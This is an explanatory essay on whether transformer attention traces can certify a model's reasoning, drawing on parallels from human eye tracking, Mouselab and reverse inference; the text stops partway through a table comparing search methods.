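# Can attention traces certify what reasoning a model performed?

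## What is an attention trace, and what would it have to certify?

ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's distinctive operation is attention, which moves information between places in a text. Each time it runs, a transformer computes many attention weights. Each weight is a number between 0 and 1, the share given to one place in the text when the model gathers information for another. Anyone who can see inside the model can save these weights. An attention trace is the saved record or a summary of it.

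Such a record looks like a log of what the model was thinking about. A heat map of the weights highlights some words more than others, much as a map of a reader's gaze would. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) attributes early research interest in attention to this openness and to the similarity to human reading. But whether the record supports a conclusion about the model's computation depends on what the weights do inside the model and on how much the conclusion claims.

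### How a transformer works

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. To compute these probabilities, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) explains, the model keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. The vector starts as an embedding, which the model learned in training for the token at that position, and every layer of the network adds something to it.

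*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. It describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer passes information to later layers by adding to the stream. The vector has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) has 96 layers.

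A layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and copy information from one position to another. The feed-forward block then applies the same transformation to the vector at each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) says that attention heads mainly route and combine information, while feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve facts the model has learned. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

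An invented medical case illustrates what a single head does. A patient's record lists a blood potassium of 6.8 millimoles per litre, well above the normal range of roughly 3.5 to 5. A doctor asks the model whether the patient can start spironolactone, a drug that tends to raise potassium. The model is about to answer "no".

At the last position before the answer, one head computes a query from the running vector there and a key from the vector at each position so far. It compares the query with each key and gives closer matches higher scores. A standard function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. Suppose the potassium value gets 0.62, the name of the drug gets 0.21, and scattered words elsewhere in the record share the remaining 0.17. The head also computes a value vector for each position, which holds the content it can pass on. It multiplies each value vector by that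 position's weight, adds up the products, applies another learned transformation to the sum, and adds the result to the running vector. The feed-forward block then processes the updated vector.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's choice of which positions to copy from is separable from what it copies and how it writes the result. The 0.62 describes only that choice, so it shows where the head gathered information but not what the information was.

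### What a trace contains

For one attention head, the full trace is a square table with a row for each position that gathers information and a column for each position that supplies it. Each row sums to 1, as *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) sets out. In a model that generates text from left to right, each row's entries for later positions are zero. Feed-forward blocks have no attention weights, so they do not appear in the table.

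These tables are large. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, has 144 heads, so a text of 1,000 tokens produces about 500,000 weights per head and some 72 million in all. That is too many to read, so people nearly always see a summary. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied models that answer questions about chest X-rays. To check whether attention fell on the right anatomy, they took the weights from the last text token to 256 patches of the image, averaged them over all heads and over layers 10 to 20, and kept the top tenth. Each step discards information. For example, averaging over heads can hide a single head that puts almost all its weight on one patch.

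Recording attention weights also takes deliberate setup, because FlashAttention, widely used software that makes attention faster and reduces its memory use, does not return them. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes a workaround that uses ordinary attention in the layers of interest, uses FlashAttention elsewhere, and stores the weights at reduced numerical precision, because the full tables for a run of 2,000 tokens or more can fill much of a processor's memory.

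An attention trace differs in kind from a chain of thought, the text that many current models write while working towards an answer. In the potassium case, a chain of thought might read, "The level is high and the drug would push it higher, so the patient should not take it." The model generates these sentences token by token, as it generates the answer. They describe the patient and, by implication, how the model reached its conclusion, and they can be false. An attention weight is a number the model used in its computation, not a claim about it, so errors arise only when somebody interprets it. Researchers can also record attention over a chain of thought. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) did this for school-level mathematics problems, measuring the weights that tokens in the final answer gave to tokens in the written reasoning.

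Attention traces belong to a wider class of records, which we can call allocation traces, that show where a system used a limited resource. Eye fixations are the classic human example. The eyes can rest on only one spot at a time, so a camera that follows them records how a person divided their looking across a page. Time is another limited resource. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was worth more. The clock records how long a player thought, but not which moves the player considered.

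The number of tokens a language model writes before answering is comparable to the time a player uses on a chess clock. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and their colleagues gave people and reasoning models seven types of problem. The models used the most tokens on the problems that took people longest. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) repeated the comparison with 160 short puzzles about the best explanation for an everyday event. Across seven reasoning models, the correlation between token count and human response time ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 after controlling for puzzle length. Arthur treats token count as a proxy for effort and warns that the words may not match the underlying computation.

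### Access, use and procedure

An auditor who finds the weight of 0.62 on the potassium value could draw weaker or stronger conclusions from it. The weakest is an *access claim*, which holds that the information could reach the computation. In this case, the potassium result was available at the point where the model formed its answer. A stronger *use claim* holds that the information affected the answer. If the recorded value had been 4.2, the model would have given a different answer, or at least a different degree of confidence. A *procedure claim* holds that the model processed the information by particular steps, such as comparing 6.8 with the normal range, retrieving the fact that spironolactone raises potassium, and inferring a danger.

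A model can have access to the potassium value without using it. Suppose the patient also has severe kidney disease, which is enough reason to withhold the drug. The model might answer "no" for that reason alone, with the same confidence at any potassium level. Even if the model does use the value, it may not be following the procedure. It might have learned only to answer "no" when an abnormal number appears near the drug's name. It would then respond to a change from 6.8 to 4.2 just as a careful reasoner would, but it would also refuse the drug to a patient whose potassium was too low, at 2.8, and whom the drug might help.

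*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) measures the gap between access and use. It defines the available information, I(V; H), as how much the model's internal state H reveals about a true value V, and the used information, I(V; Y), as how much the model's answer Y reveals about V. The ratio of used to available information lies between 0 and 1, because the model computes the answer from the state, so the answer cannot carry more information about V than the state does. A ratio near 0 means that the model holds the right value internally but its answers barely reflect it. The ratio is a statistic over many prompts, and a high one would not show that the model got the value from the laboratory entry. Its answers would follow the potassium level just as well if it picked up the level from a doctor's remark elsewhere in the record.

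A direct way to test whether a model used a piece of information is to change that information and see how the answer changes. Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, did this with five openly available models. They split each case into separate findings, such as symptoms, items of history and laboratory statements, and hid different combinations of them. They then measured the margin between one diagnosis and its closest rival, as a difference in log probability. In one test they removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles, from cases of that disease. The margin for the correct diagnosis fell by 9.50 in a Qwen model, which still ranked it first, and by 6.13 in BioMistral, which switched to another diagnosis. A model can therefore use a finding to a greater or lesser degree, and checking only the final answer would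 have missed the Qwen model's use of the family history.

Liao and colleagues found that models sometimes used information in ways that made no medical sense. The statement that a patient had not travelled recently raised one model's support for an asthma attack, an effect that medical reviewers judged invalid. Liao and colleagues do not claim to have recovered the models' hidden reasoning, which would have been a procedure claim.

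How an experimenter changes an item also matters. If the auditor deletes the potassium entry, the answer may shift merely because the record now has an odd gap. Replacing 6.8 with 4.2 tests whether the number itself matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns models' explanations of their own answers, includes this contrast in its definition of "causal access". Under that definition, swapping one cue for another inside the model must move the explanation towards the new cue, and by more than a matched change that carries no information about which cue is present. In this report's terms, that is a claim about use, which requires much more than access. The same distinction applies to attention measurements. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports how much attention models give to reasoning steps held as internal vectors instead of words, but uses interventions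 to test whether those steps contribute anything.

Procedure claims are the hardest to certify, because the evidence has to rule out other ways of reaching the same result. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the observation that two networks can give identical outputs for every input but compute them in different ways. Barez and colleagues accordingly assign questions about *how* a model produces a behaviour to mechanistic analysis, which uses interventions to help study internal computations. They note that it is resource-intensive and often incomplete.

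### Faithfulness and plausibility

A trace becomes an explanation when somebody offers it as one, for example by showing a doctor the heat map and saying that the model rejected the drug because of the potassium result. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the computation that produced the output. The terms come from earlier work, but Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers kept conflating them. To illustrate the harm, they describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but wrong explanation, and mistakes that explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

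Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine an explanation system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlights looked sensible, so they would do better with the system than without it. Yet the highlights would misrepresent every decision. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore exclude human judgements of quality and users' success at a task from any test of faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

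Medical studies illustrate both plausibility and faithfulness. *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (2025) reports that medical experts' opinions of how well attention weights explained a document classifier varied significantly with how the weights were displayed. Changing the display can therefore change plausibility without changing the computation. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested faithfulness by covering each patch of an X-ray in turn and measuring how much the model's answer changed. In the basic version of MedGemma, Google's medical model, patches with more attention tended very slightly to matter less, with a correlation of −0.098. When the model reports an enlarged heart, a heat map that highlights the heart can still look reassuring to a radiologist. Sadanandan and Behzadan warn against relying on that impression, though they do not claim that all such explanations fail.

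The potassium heat map is plausible because a doctor would have looked at the same number. Whether it is faithful depends on what the person showing it means by it. It may be accurate as a claim about what information the model accessed but wrong as a claim about the procedure the model followed. Evidence for either claim makes it more likely to be true. Certifying a claim, in He and colleagues' sense, means following a rule that leads us to assert it wrongly no more often than a stated rate, whatever the model's true mechanism is.

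## What can be inferred from where people look?

Psychologists were trying to infer hidden reasoning long before anyone recorded an attention weight. They cannot observe a person's reasoning directly, but they can record eye movements, hand movements and speech while the person reasons. Decision researchers use these records to work out how people reach their choices, a method called process tracing. *Process-tracing methods in decision making* (2017), a survey of the field, covers spoken reports, movements, bodily signals and brain measurements. Of all these records, gaze is the closest counterpart of an attention trace.

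### Tracing a decision

Choices alone reveal little about how people make them. Suppose a woman is shown the rent, size and commuting time of several flats and picks the cheapest. She may have weighed all three and found that flat best overall, or she may have considered only the rent. Schulte-Mecklenbeck, Kühberger and Ranyard (2011), in *The role of process data in the development and testing of process models*, point out that one choice often fits several theories. They argue that a theory about mental steps should therefore be tested against evidence about the steps as well as the outcome.

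An eye tracker records a person's gaze, and its software divides the recording into fixations, when the eye rests on one spot, and saccades, the quick jumps in between. Mouselab, a computer program, tracks what information a person looks at through their use of a mouse. It shows a table of closed boxes. For someone choosing a flat, the table might have a row for each flat and a column for each feature. A box shows its contents only when the person opens it, and the program logs which boxes they open, in what order and for how long. An earlier version of the method used cards in envelopes.

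The order in which people open the boxes can hint at their strategy. People who give each flat an overall score tend to open all the boxes for one flat before moving to the next (search by option), while those who first rule out every flat above a certain rent tend to go down the rent column (search by attribute). John Payne, who pioneered the method in 1976, summarised a whole search as the ratio of moves within an option to moves between options.

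Böckenholt and Hynan pointed out in 1994 that this ratio ignores the shape of the table. In a table of three flats and six features, each box shares its flat with five other boxes and its feature with only two. A person who opened boxes at random would therefore make two and a half times as many moves within a flat as along a feature, and would seem to be searching by option. With six flats and three features, the same person would seem to be searching by attribute. Böckenholt and Hynan proposed an index that corrects for the numbers of options and attributes, and by 2011 it was the preferred measure.

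Even a corrected index describes only how a person searched, and inferring their strategy from it requires a further argument. For example, a person might read the table flat by flat, memorise it, and then compare the rents in their head. Mouselab would record a search by option, although the person decided by attribute. The record is strongest as evidence of which information the person accessed, because nobody can read a closed box. However, the effort of opening boxes may change how people search.

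Researchers have still learned things from process tracing that they could not learn from choices. In one line of work described by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues, people receive only the outline of a decision and must ask for anything else they want to know. They often do not ask for probabilities, and look instead for ways to control what happens. Standard experiments with gambles had hidden this by giving everyone the probabilities at the start. In another experiment, Horstmann and colleagues told some people to deliberate and others to go by intuition. The deliberating group made more fixations and returned to information more often, but their individual fixations did not last longer, even though fixation length might seem the more natural measure of thought.

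### The eye-mind assumption

The best-known link between looking and thinking is the eye-mind assumption, which Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter stated in 1980 as part of a theory of reading. They assumed that a reader's eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is processing it. If so, how long someone looks at a word measures how long they spend processing it.

The anatomy of the eye gives some support to the eye-mind assumption. Henderson, Shinkareva and colleagues (2013) explain in *Predicting Cognitive State from Eye Movements* that people see fine detail only near the point of fixation and move their eyes three or four times a second to bring new things into that area. Someone who needs to read a small number in a laboratory report usually has to look at it. But Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) still describe the use of the assumption as contentious in *The fundamentals of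 eye tracking part 2*, a guide for new researchers.

One objection to inferring attention from gaze is that people can attend covertly, to something other than what their eyes are pointing at. A driver can watch the car ahead while keeping track of a cyclist at the edge of view. In a passage that Hooge and colleagues quote, Keith Rayner, a leading researcher on reading, contends that in tasks like reading the eyes and attention are mostly in the same place, and that when they separate, attention has moved ahead to where the eyes will land next. If so, a gaze record lags slightly behind attention but is still useful. This reply works best for reading and similar tasks, in which people are free to move their eyes and have a reason to do so.

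Readers often skip short, predictable words such as "the" and still understand the sentence, because they see the skipped word in peripheral vision or guess it. So the absence of a fixation does not prove that the person lacked the information.

Memory breaks the link between gaze and thought more completely, because people can use information they are no longer looking at. A doctor might read the potassium result in a patient's record, turn to the list of drugs, and decide against spironolactone while looking at its name but relying heavily on the potassium value. People can also fixate words without the processing that Just and Carpenter's assumption requires. Most readers have reached the bottom of a page and realised that they were thinking about something else.

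Fixations also depend on researchers' choices. Hooge and colleagues note that changing the settings of a common detection program can change how many fixations it finds and how long they last. Some reading researchers discard fixations under 50 milliseconds because they assume that ongoing thought does not control them, so a theory about thinking shapes the data later used to study thinking. Hooge and colleagues also warn that once a field stops debating a measure, newcomers may confuse it with what it is meant to measure.

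### Does gaze shape a choice or follow it?

When people choose between two snacks, they tend to look longer at the one they pick, and usually look at it last. The obvious explanation is that looking helps to produce the choice. A widely used theory, the attentional drift-diffusion model, makes this precise. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which starts at zero. If the total reaches an upper limit, the person picks the left item, and if it reaches a lower limit, they pick the right one. At each moment the total changes as follows:

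- while the person looks left: d × (left value − θ × right value) + noise
- while the person looks right: d × (θ × left value − right value) + noise

Here d sets the speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of whichever item the person is not looking at. The original study of food choices, by Krajbich and colleagues in 2010, put θ at 0.3, a discount of 70%. If the left snack has a value of 6, the right one has a value of 5, and d is 1, then looking left pushes the total up by 4.5 on average, and looking right pushes it down by 3.2.

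In *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (2026), Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen tested this theory, which Krajbich had helped create, on data from six earlier food-choice studies. In these studies, hungry volunteers rated snacks one by one, either on a scale or by stating what they would pay. They then chose between pairs while an eye tracker followed their gaze.

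Subtracting the second expression from the first gives the effect of looking left instead of right, which is d × (1 − θ) × (left value + right value). Gaze should therefore have more influence when both snacks are appealing. The difference is 7.7 in the example, but would be only 2.1 for snacks worth 2 and 1. So the last item a person looks at should predict their choice better when the two values have a larger sum. Zylberberg and colleagues could check this in four of the datasets, and found either no significant relationship or one in the opposite direction.

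Another test examined choices that went against a person's own ratings. If looking drives choice, someone who picks the snack they had rated lower has probably looked at it for unusually long. The extra looking time for the chosen item should then be greater in these choices than in ordinary ones, but it was not significantly different in any dataset.

Zylberberg and colleagues offered a rival model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. The person makes up their mind, their eyes move to the chosen snack about a third of a second later, and their slower hand then presses the key. An observer who counts everything before the key press as deliberation will wrongly conclude that this gaze came before the choice.

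This model reproduces much of what had seemed to favour the older theory, including the tendency to look last at the chosen item and the steady rise in looks towards it as the key press approaches. It also matches the results of both tests. Zylberberg and colleagues fitted the model to choices and response times without using the gaze data, but they set the delay of the eye movement to make the effects the right size. That delay is also long compared with the roughly 100 milliseconds between the brain signal that marks the commitment and the eye movement in monkeys trained to report a decision with their eyes.

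People became even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after pressing the key, when looking could no longer affect the choice. This fits the idea that people look at a snack because they have chosen it, but the rejected snack usually disappeared from the screen at that moment, which gave them another reason to look at the remaining one.

The rival model underestimates how strongly total looking time predicts choice. When people looked at the snacks two or three times before choosing, they were more likely to choose the first snack they looked at if their first look was longer. Under the rival model, there should be no such link, because people had not yet decided on those trials. A combination of the two models did not fit all the data either. Zylberberg and colleagues conclude that gaze before a key press probably reflects some deliberation and some looking after the decision.

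Even when people look longer at the option they choose, they don't necessarily like it more. Sepulveda, Usher and colleagues (2020), in *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value*, asked 31 hungry people to pick either the snack they wanted or the snack they wanted to avoid. When picking what to avoid, people looked longer at the snack they liked less, so an observer who did not know the instruction would have mistaken it for the one they preferred. A separate group of 32 looked longer at the circle with more dots when asked to pick the one with more, and at the circle with fewer dots when asked to pick the one with fewer.

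When Sepulveda and colleagues removed the last two fixations of every trial in this experiment, looking time still predicted the selection under both instructions. Zylberberg and colleagues' suggestion that people were simply looking at whatever they had just selected does not easily explain all of this.

These correlations cannot show whether gaze influences choice or choice influences gaze, so other researchers have intervened, for example by showing one item for longer. A meta-analysis cited by Zylberberg and colleagues found that such manipulations typically shift choices by only about 2 to 4% from a 50% baseline. Such a small effect is hard to reconcile with a 70% discount on everything a person is not looking at. Some of the influence that the original theory attributes to gaze may come from looks that followed the decision.

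*Exploiting the dynamics of gaze to modulate the evaluation of risky prospects* (Le Pelley and Newell, 2026) tested a subtler intervention on 217 students in two experiments. Each trial offered a choice between a guaranteed number of points and a 50% chance of a larger number, and the computer secretly marked one option as the target. Once the student had looked at the target's side of the screen for at least 750 milliseconds and the other side for at least 250, both options vanished and a prompt to choose appeared. If the student had not met both thresholds within three seconds, the prompt appeared anyway.

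After each choice, the computer made the chosen option slightly worse and the other slightly better, so the offers closed in on the point where the student had no preference. Averaged over the two experiments, students treated a sure 100 points as equal to a 50% chance of 283 when the target was the safe option, and to a 50% chance of 266 when it was the risky one. Stopping them while they looked at the gamble made them accept a slightly worse gamble. On easy trials, where one option was plainly better, students chose it more than 95% of the time, which shows they were not choosing blindly.

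Total looking time could not explain the shift, because across all trials in the first experiment, students looked at the target for less time on average (746 milliseconds) than at the other option (919 milliseconds). But their last look was at the target on about 88% of trials. Le Pelley and Newell take this as evidence that gaze has a causal influence on how people evaluate risk, and that the last look matters most.

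Their procedure allows another explanation. The students looked wherever they liked, and the computer controlled only when they chose. If preferences waver during a decision and people's eyes drift towards whichever option is ahead, a prompt triggered by a look at the gamble would tend to come while people were leaning towards it. The prompt would then shift their choices even if looking itself had no effect. The experiments show that a choice can depend on when somebody interrupts the decision. Separating the effect of looking from the effect of timing requires experiments that also control where people look, and those have found small effects.

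### The Yarbus dispute

In 1967 the Soviet psychologist Alfred Yarbus published recordings of eye movements that seemed to allow inferences beyond which of two snacks somebody wants. A viewer looked seven times, for three minutes each, at a painting by Ilya Repin in which a man returns unexpectedly from exile to his family. The viewer had no particular task the first time, and then followed instructions such as to estimate the people's ages or remember their clothes. The paths of the eyes over the picture looked strikingly different each time. Many readers concluded that one could infer from the path what the viewer was trying to do.

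Yarbus had shown how the instruction affected the gaze of one viewer, whose head could not move and whose eye had a device attached to it. Inferring the instruction from gaze is a separate problem, which Greene, Liu and Wolfe studied in 2012. Their participants looked at each photograph for ten seconds to memorise it, judge what decade it came from, assess the people in it or judge how wealthy they were. The researchers summarised each recording with measures such as the number of fixations, their average length and the share of the picture they covered. They then trained classifiers to identify the task from these measures.

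The classifiers identified the task correctly 25.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the four tasks. But from the same recordings, classifiers could identify the picture and the person viewing it better than chance. Greene, Liu and Wolfe also drew the eye movements over the photographs and asked people to name the task. These judges saw 100 such images and did no better than chance, as Bahle, Mills and Dodd (2017) recount in *Human classifier*.

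Borji and Itti (2014), in *Defending Yarbus*, reanalyzed the same recordings with a different classifier and more information, including where the first five fixations fell. Their classifier identified the task correctly 34.12% of the time, which is very unlikely to be luck. In a new experiment, they had 21 people view 15 scenes, including Repin's painting, under Yarbus's seven instructions. The classifier was right 24.21% of the time, compared with 14.29% for guessing.

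Others did better still with the 2012 recordings. According to *Convolutional neural networks can decode eye movement data* (Cole, Kuntzelman and colleagues, 2021), Kanan and colleagues reached 37.9% accuracy in *Predicting an observer's task using multi-fixation pattern analysis*, and Haji-Abolhassani and Clark reached 59.64% with a statistical model of how gaze moves between clusters of fixations.

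Greene, Liu and Wolfe could justifiably conclude that their summaries and classifiers did not reveal the task, and that people could not identify it from the drawn paths. They could not conclude that the recordings lacked the information, because a failure to decode something always depends on the decoder, and others later found the information there. Borji and Itti could justifiably conclude that eye movements carry some information about the task, but on the 2012 data their classifier was still wrong about two recordings in three. A result can be highly statistically significant across thousands of recordings and still be of little use for drawing conclusions about one particular person.

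Decoding accuracy depends heavily on which tasks a classifier has to tell apart. Henderson and colleagues had 12 people read text, scan rows of meaningless shapes as if reading, search scenes for a small letter, and memorise scenes. A classifier that used only the timing and size of their eye movements, and not where they looked, named the task correctly about 75% of the time within a session and 68% of the time across two different days, compared with 25% for guessing. Reading was the easiest task to identify because it produces such regular eye movements, but the classifier could also tell search from memorisation about 80% of the time within a session, even though both used the same kind of photograph. Everyone did the tasks in the same order on both days, so fatigue or boredom could have helped the classifier.

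A much larger repeat of Yarbus's experiment had the same weakness. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement analysis through compositional modeling*, showed Repin's painting to 144 people under seven instructions. They measured the share of time each person spent looking at seven regions, such as the returning man, the children and the furniture. From these shares, a classifier identified the instruction correctly 51.7% of the time. People estimating how long the man had been away spent over half their time looking at him. But every participant received the instructions in the same order, so the classifier may have learned partly to tell a first look at the painting from a seventh.

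The classifier in that study often confused people who were remembering the clothes with people who were estimating the ages. Both tasks require looking at the people in the picture, and the time spent on each region does not reveal whether a viewer was thinking about their clothes or their ages.

Human judges can sometimes do better than those in the 2012 study. Bahle and colleagues asked 110 untrained students to say whether eye movements came from someone searching a scene, memorising it or rating how pleasant it was. When the students saw only the fixations on a black background, they recognised search 62% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. When they could also see the scene, they recognised search 45% of the time, seemingly because the picture distracted them. All the recordings of each task came from a single viewer, though, so search might have been easy to recognise because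 that viewer searched in an unusually typical way.

Identifying a person's task from their eye movements also doesn't show how they performed it. Cole and colleagues distinguish a task (what the experimenter tells people to do) from the mental processes people use to do it. They add that different processes may produce indistinguishable eye movements. One person might memorise the clothes in the painting by silently naming each garment, and another by picturing it. A perfect task classifier would label both "remember the clothes" without identifying either method.

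### Reverse inference

The Yarbus dispute depends on the difference between the probability of a gaze pattern given a mental process and the probability of the process given the pattern. Experiments usually measure the first, but an observer with a recording wants to know the second. Inferring a mental process from a measurement is called reverse inference.

The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack set out the logic in 2006 for brain imaging, where researchers often saw activity in some region and announced that the person must be feeling fear or expecting a reward. Poldrack used Bayes' theorem, which in terms of odds is:

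posterior odds = prior odds × P(trace | process) / P(trace | no process)

The prior odds describe how likely the process was before anyone saw the trace. The likelihood ratio compares how often the trace appears with the process and without it. A trace that always accompanies a process provides no evidence for it if the trace appears just as often when the process is absent.

Suppose half of the people choosing flats rule out expensive ones first, and 60% of them search mainly by attribute, compared with 20% of the people who use some other strategy. The likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3, so seeing someone search mainly by attribute raises the odds that they rule out expensive flats first from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. If only one person in ten used that strategy, the same search pattern would raise the probability from 10% to just 25%. Base rates matter so much in monitoring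 AI systems for the same reason.

Poldrack's own example was Broca's area, a brain region that textbooks associate with language. He searched a database of published imaging results and found activity there in about 19% of the comparisons that involved language and about 8% of those that did not, a ratio of roughly 2.3. If someone thought there was a 50% chance that a person was using language, seeing activity in Broca's area should raise that only to 69%. This is weaker evidence than in the invented case of the flats, even though it concerns one of the most famous links between a brain region and a function.

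The ratio is low because the same brain region takes part in many activities. Cao and Reimann (2020), in *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience*, reviewed more than 50 imaging studies of consumers. Their table shows that different studies took insula activity as a sign of expected loss, reward, concern for others, the sensory qualities of food and interpersonal love. A researcher who sees activity in the insula can choose whichever interpretation suits the experiment.

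Decoding results can be put on the same scale. With four equally common tasks, the prior odds on any one of them are 1 to 3. When Borji and Itti's classifier named a task from the 2012 recordings, it was right 34.12% of the time, or odds of about 1 to 1.9. On average, its answer multiplied the odds by about 1.55, less than Poldrack's 2.3. This figure applies only if the viewer is doing one of the four tasks. The classifier would still give one of the four labels to a person who was daydreaming or counting the windows. *Cognitive strategies revealed by clustering eye movement transitions* notes that most research on inference from gaze deals with cases in which the researchers already know the task or strategy.

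Current studies still rely on reverse inference, often with careful wording. In *Visual Attention and Strategic Sophistication in the Strategic Environment Effect* (Funaki, Koriyama and colleagues, 2026), 102 students played guessing games in groups of four. Each player picked a whole number from 0 to 10 and tried to come closest to a target, which rose with the average of the others' picks in one version and fell as that average rose in the other. In the second version, students looked more often at the important parts of the payoff table and shifted their gaze between them more. Funaki and colleagues describe this as consistent with more intensive "cognitive engagement".

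To estimate how likely it is that someone who looks back and forth is reasoning hard, we would need to know how often people do so for other reasons, such as being confused or forgetting a number. Funaki and colleagues tried to limit these other causes by simplifying the payoffs and highlighting the best responses, so that students would need less effort to read the table. This should make looking back and forth stronger evidence of reasoning, but their experiment does not measure how strong that evidence is.

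### Forward inference

Richard Henson, another brain-imaging researcher, defended a different use of the same data, which he called forward inference. A researcher starts with rival theories and works out what trace each one predicts, rather than starting with a trace and inferring the process behind it. If the predictions differ, the trace can count against one of the theories, even if the researcher doesn't know every other process that might produce it.

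One study that Cao and Reimann review, for example, tested whether people judge products the same way they judge other people, as talk of a brand's "personality" might suggest. The two kinds of judgement involved different parts of the prefrontal cortex. If they used exactly the same processes, the patterns of brain activity should have matched, so the difference counts against that theory even if nobody knows what either region does.

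Process tracing can test more detailed predictions. According to the priority heuristic, a theory of how people choose between gambles, people compare one feature at a time, starting with the worst outcome of each gamble, and stop when they find a large enough difference. The theory had predicted choices well, but it also implies that people should look at the worst outcomes more often and for longer than at the best ones. In 2008, Johnson, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Willemsen tested this with a web version of Mouselab and found that people's searches were largely inconsistent with the theory, a problem that the choices alone would not have exposed.

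Zylberberg and colleagues' reanalysis of food choices is also forward inference. Their equations predicted how gaze would vary with the value of the snacks, and it did not vary that way. Their replacement theory then failed some tests too. This is common, because the method can only eliminate theories that somebody has thought of, and a theory that survives may just not have been tested hard enough yet.

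Forward inference also depends on an assumption linking the theory to the trace. The test of the priority heuristic assumes that people open boxes in roughly the order they compare the contents. A defender could reply that people first read the whole table and then apply the heuristic from memory, in which case the order of opening would reveal little. Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state in advance what a theory implies for the recordings, and to check one kind of record against another. The defender would then have to predict that people open most of the boxes before they settle on a gamble and, if they think aloud, mention the worst outcomes first.

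## Does observing the process change it?

Opening boxes with a mouse and thinking aloud both take extra work, which may change how people decide. Psychologists call this reactivity. Double and Birney (2019), in *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, define it as a change in people's behaviour or performance in response to measurement or observation. A strongly reactive method can accurately record a process that would not have happened without it.

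Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, distinguish reactivity from inaccuracy. Suppose the woman choosing a flat talks through her decision. If talking makes her notice that she has ignored the commute, so she picks a different flat, her report may be accurate, but the method was reactive. If she says she compared the rents when she just liked the first flat she saw, her report is inaccurate even though talking didn't change how she chose.

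Testing for reactivity is difficult because nobody has a record of the undisturbed process. Researchers mostly have some people work with the recording method and others without it, then check whether accuracy, speed or choices differ. Russo and colleagues point out that the process could change without affecting any of these, so finding no difference is some evidence, but not proof, that the method left the process unchanged.

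### Mouselab against eye tracking

In 1996, Lohse and Johnson compared Mouselab with eye tracking. People chose between apartments and between gambles, and the two methods gave significantly different results on ten measures, including which options people chose. With Mouselab, people took longer to gather information, searched more systematically, went back to the same information less often, and looked at a larger share of it.

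This is probably because moving a mouse takes more time and effort than moving the eyes, which gives people a reason to look once, remember the number and plan where to look next. Some of the orderliness in Mouselab records may therefore result from having to use the mouse.

A 2008 Swiss study found smaller differences. In its second experiment, 27 students used both methods to choose among sets of four mobile phones, or to decline to choose. Mouselab changed how long and how often they looked, but had little effect on what they looked at or in what order. They took 37 seconds per decision with Mouselab and 20 with eye tracking. The 20 students with usable gaze recordings averaged 22 looks with Mouselab and 42 with eye tracking, but most of the additional looks were returns to boxes they had already seen. They looked at about the same number of different boxes (15 and 17), and most of them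 searched by attribute under both methods.

Several aspects of the phone study's design could explain why it found less. The students had picked and ranked the features they cared about in advance, and the screen listed the most important at the top, which may have guided their search similarly with both methods. The boxes were also so large that students could not read one while looking at its neighbour, so even with eye tracking they had to read the table box by box. Each student used both methods, so habits could carry over from one to the other, and several of the differences did depend on which method came first. A sample of 20 can also easily miss a modest effect.

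The phone study also provides little evidence about the most worrying of Lohse and Johnson's findings, the difference in choices. Students saw some sets of phones twice, once with each method, and made the same choice 73% of the time. The researchers did not measure how often students would switch when the method stayed the same, so either the change of method or ordinary inconsistency could explain the switches.

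Unlike eye tracking, Mouselab hides the information and makes people use their hands. Franco-Watkins and Johnson (2011), in *Applying the decision moving window to risky choice*, separated these two differences by having 78 students choose between gambles in three groups of 26. One group saw all the numbers while a camera tracked their eyes. Another uncovered hidden numbers one at a time with a mouse, and the third uncovered them by looking at them.

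| | All numbers visible | Hidden until looked at | Hidden until the mouse reached them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks per choice | 18.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Average length of a look | 271 ms | 475 ms | 574 ms |
| Share of looks that were returns | 49% | 31% | 38% |

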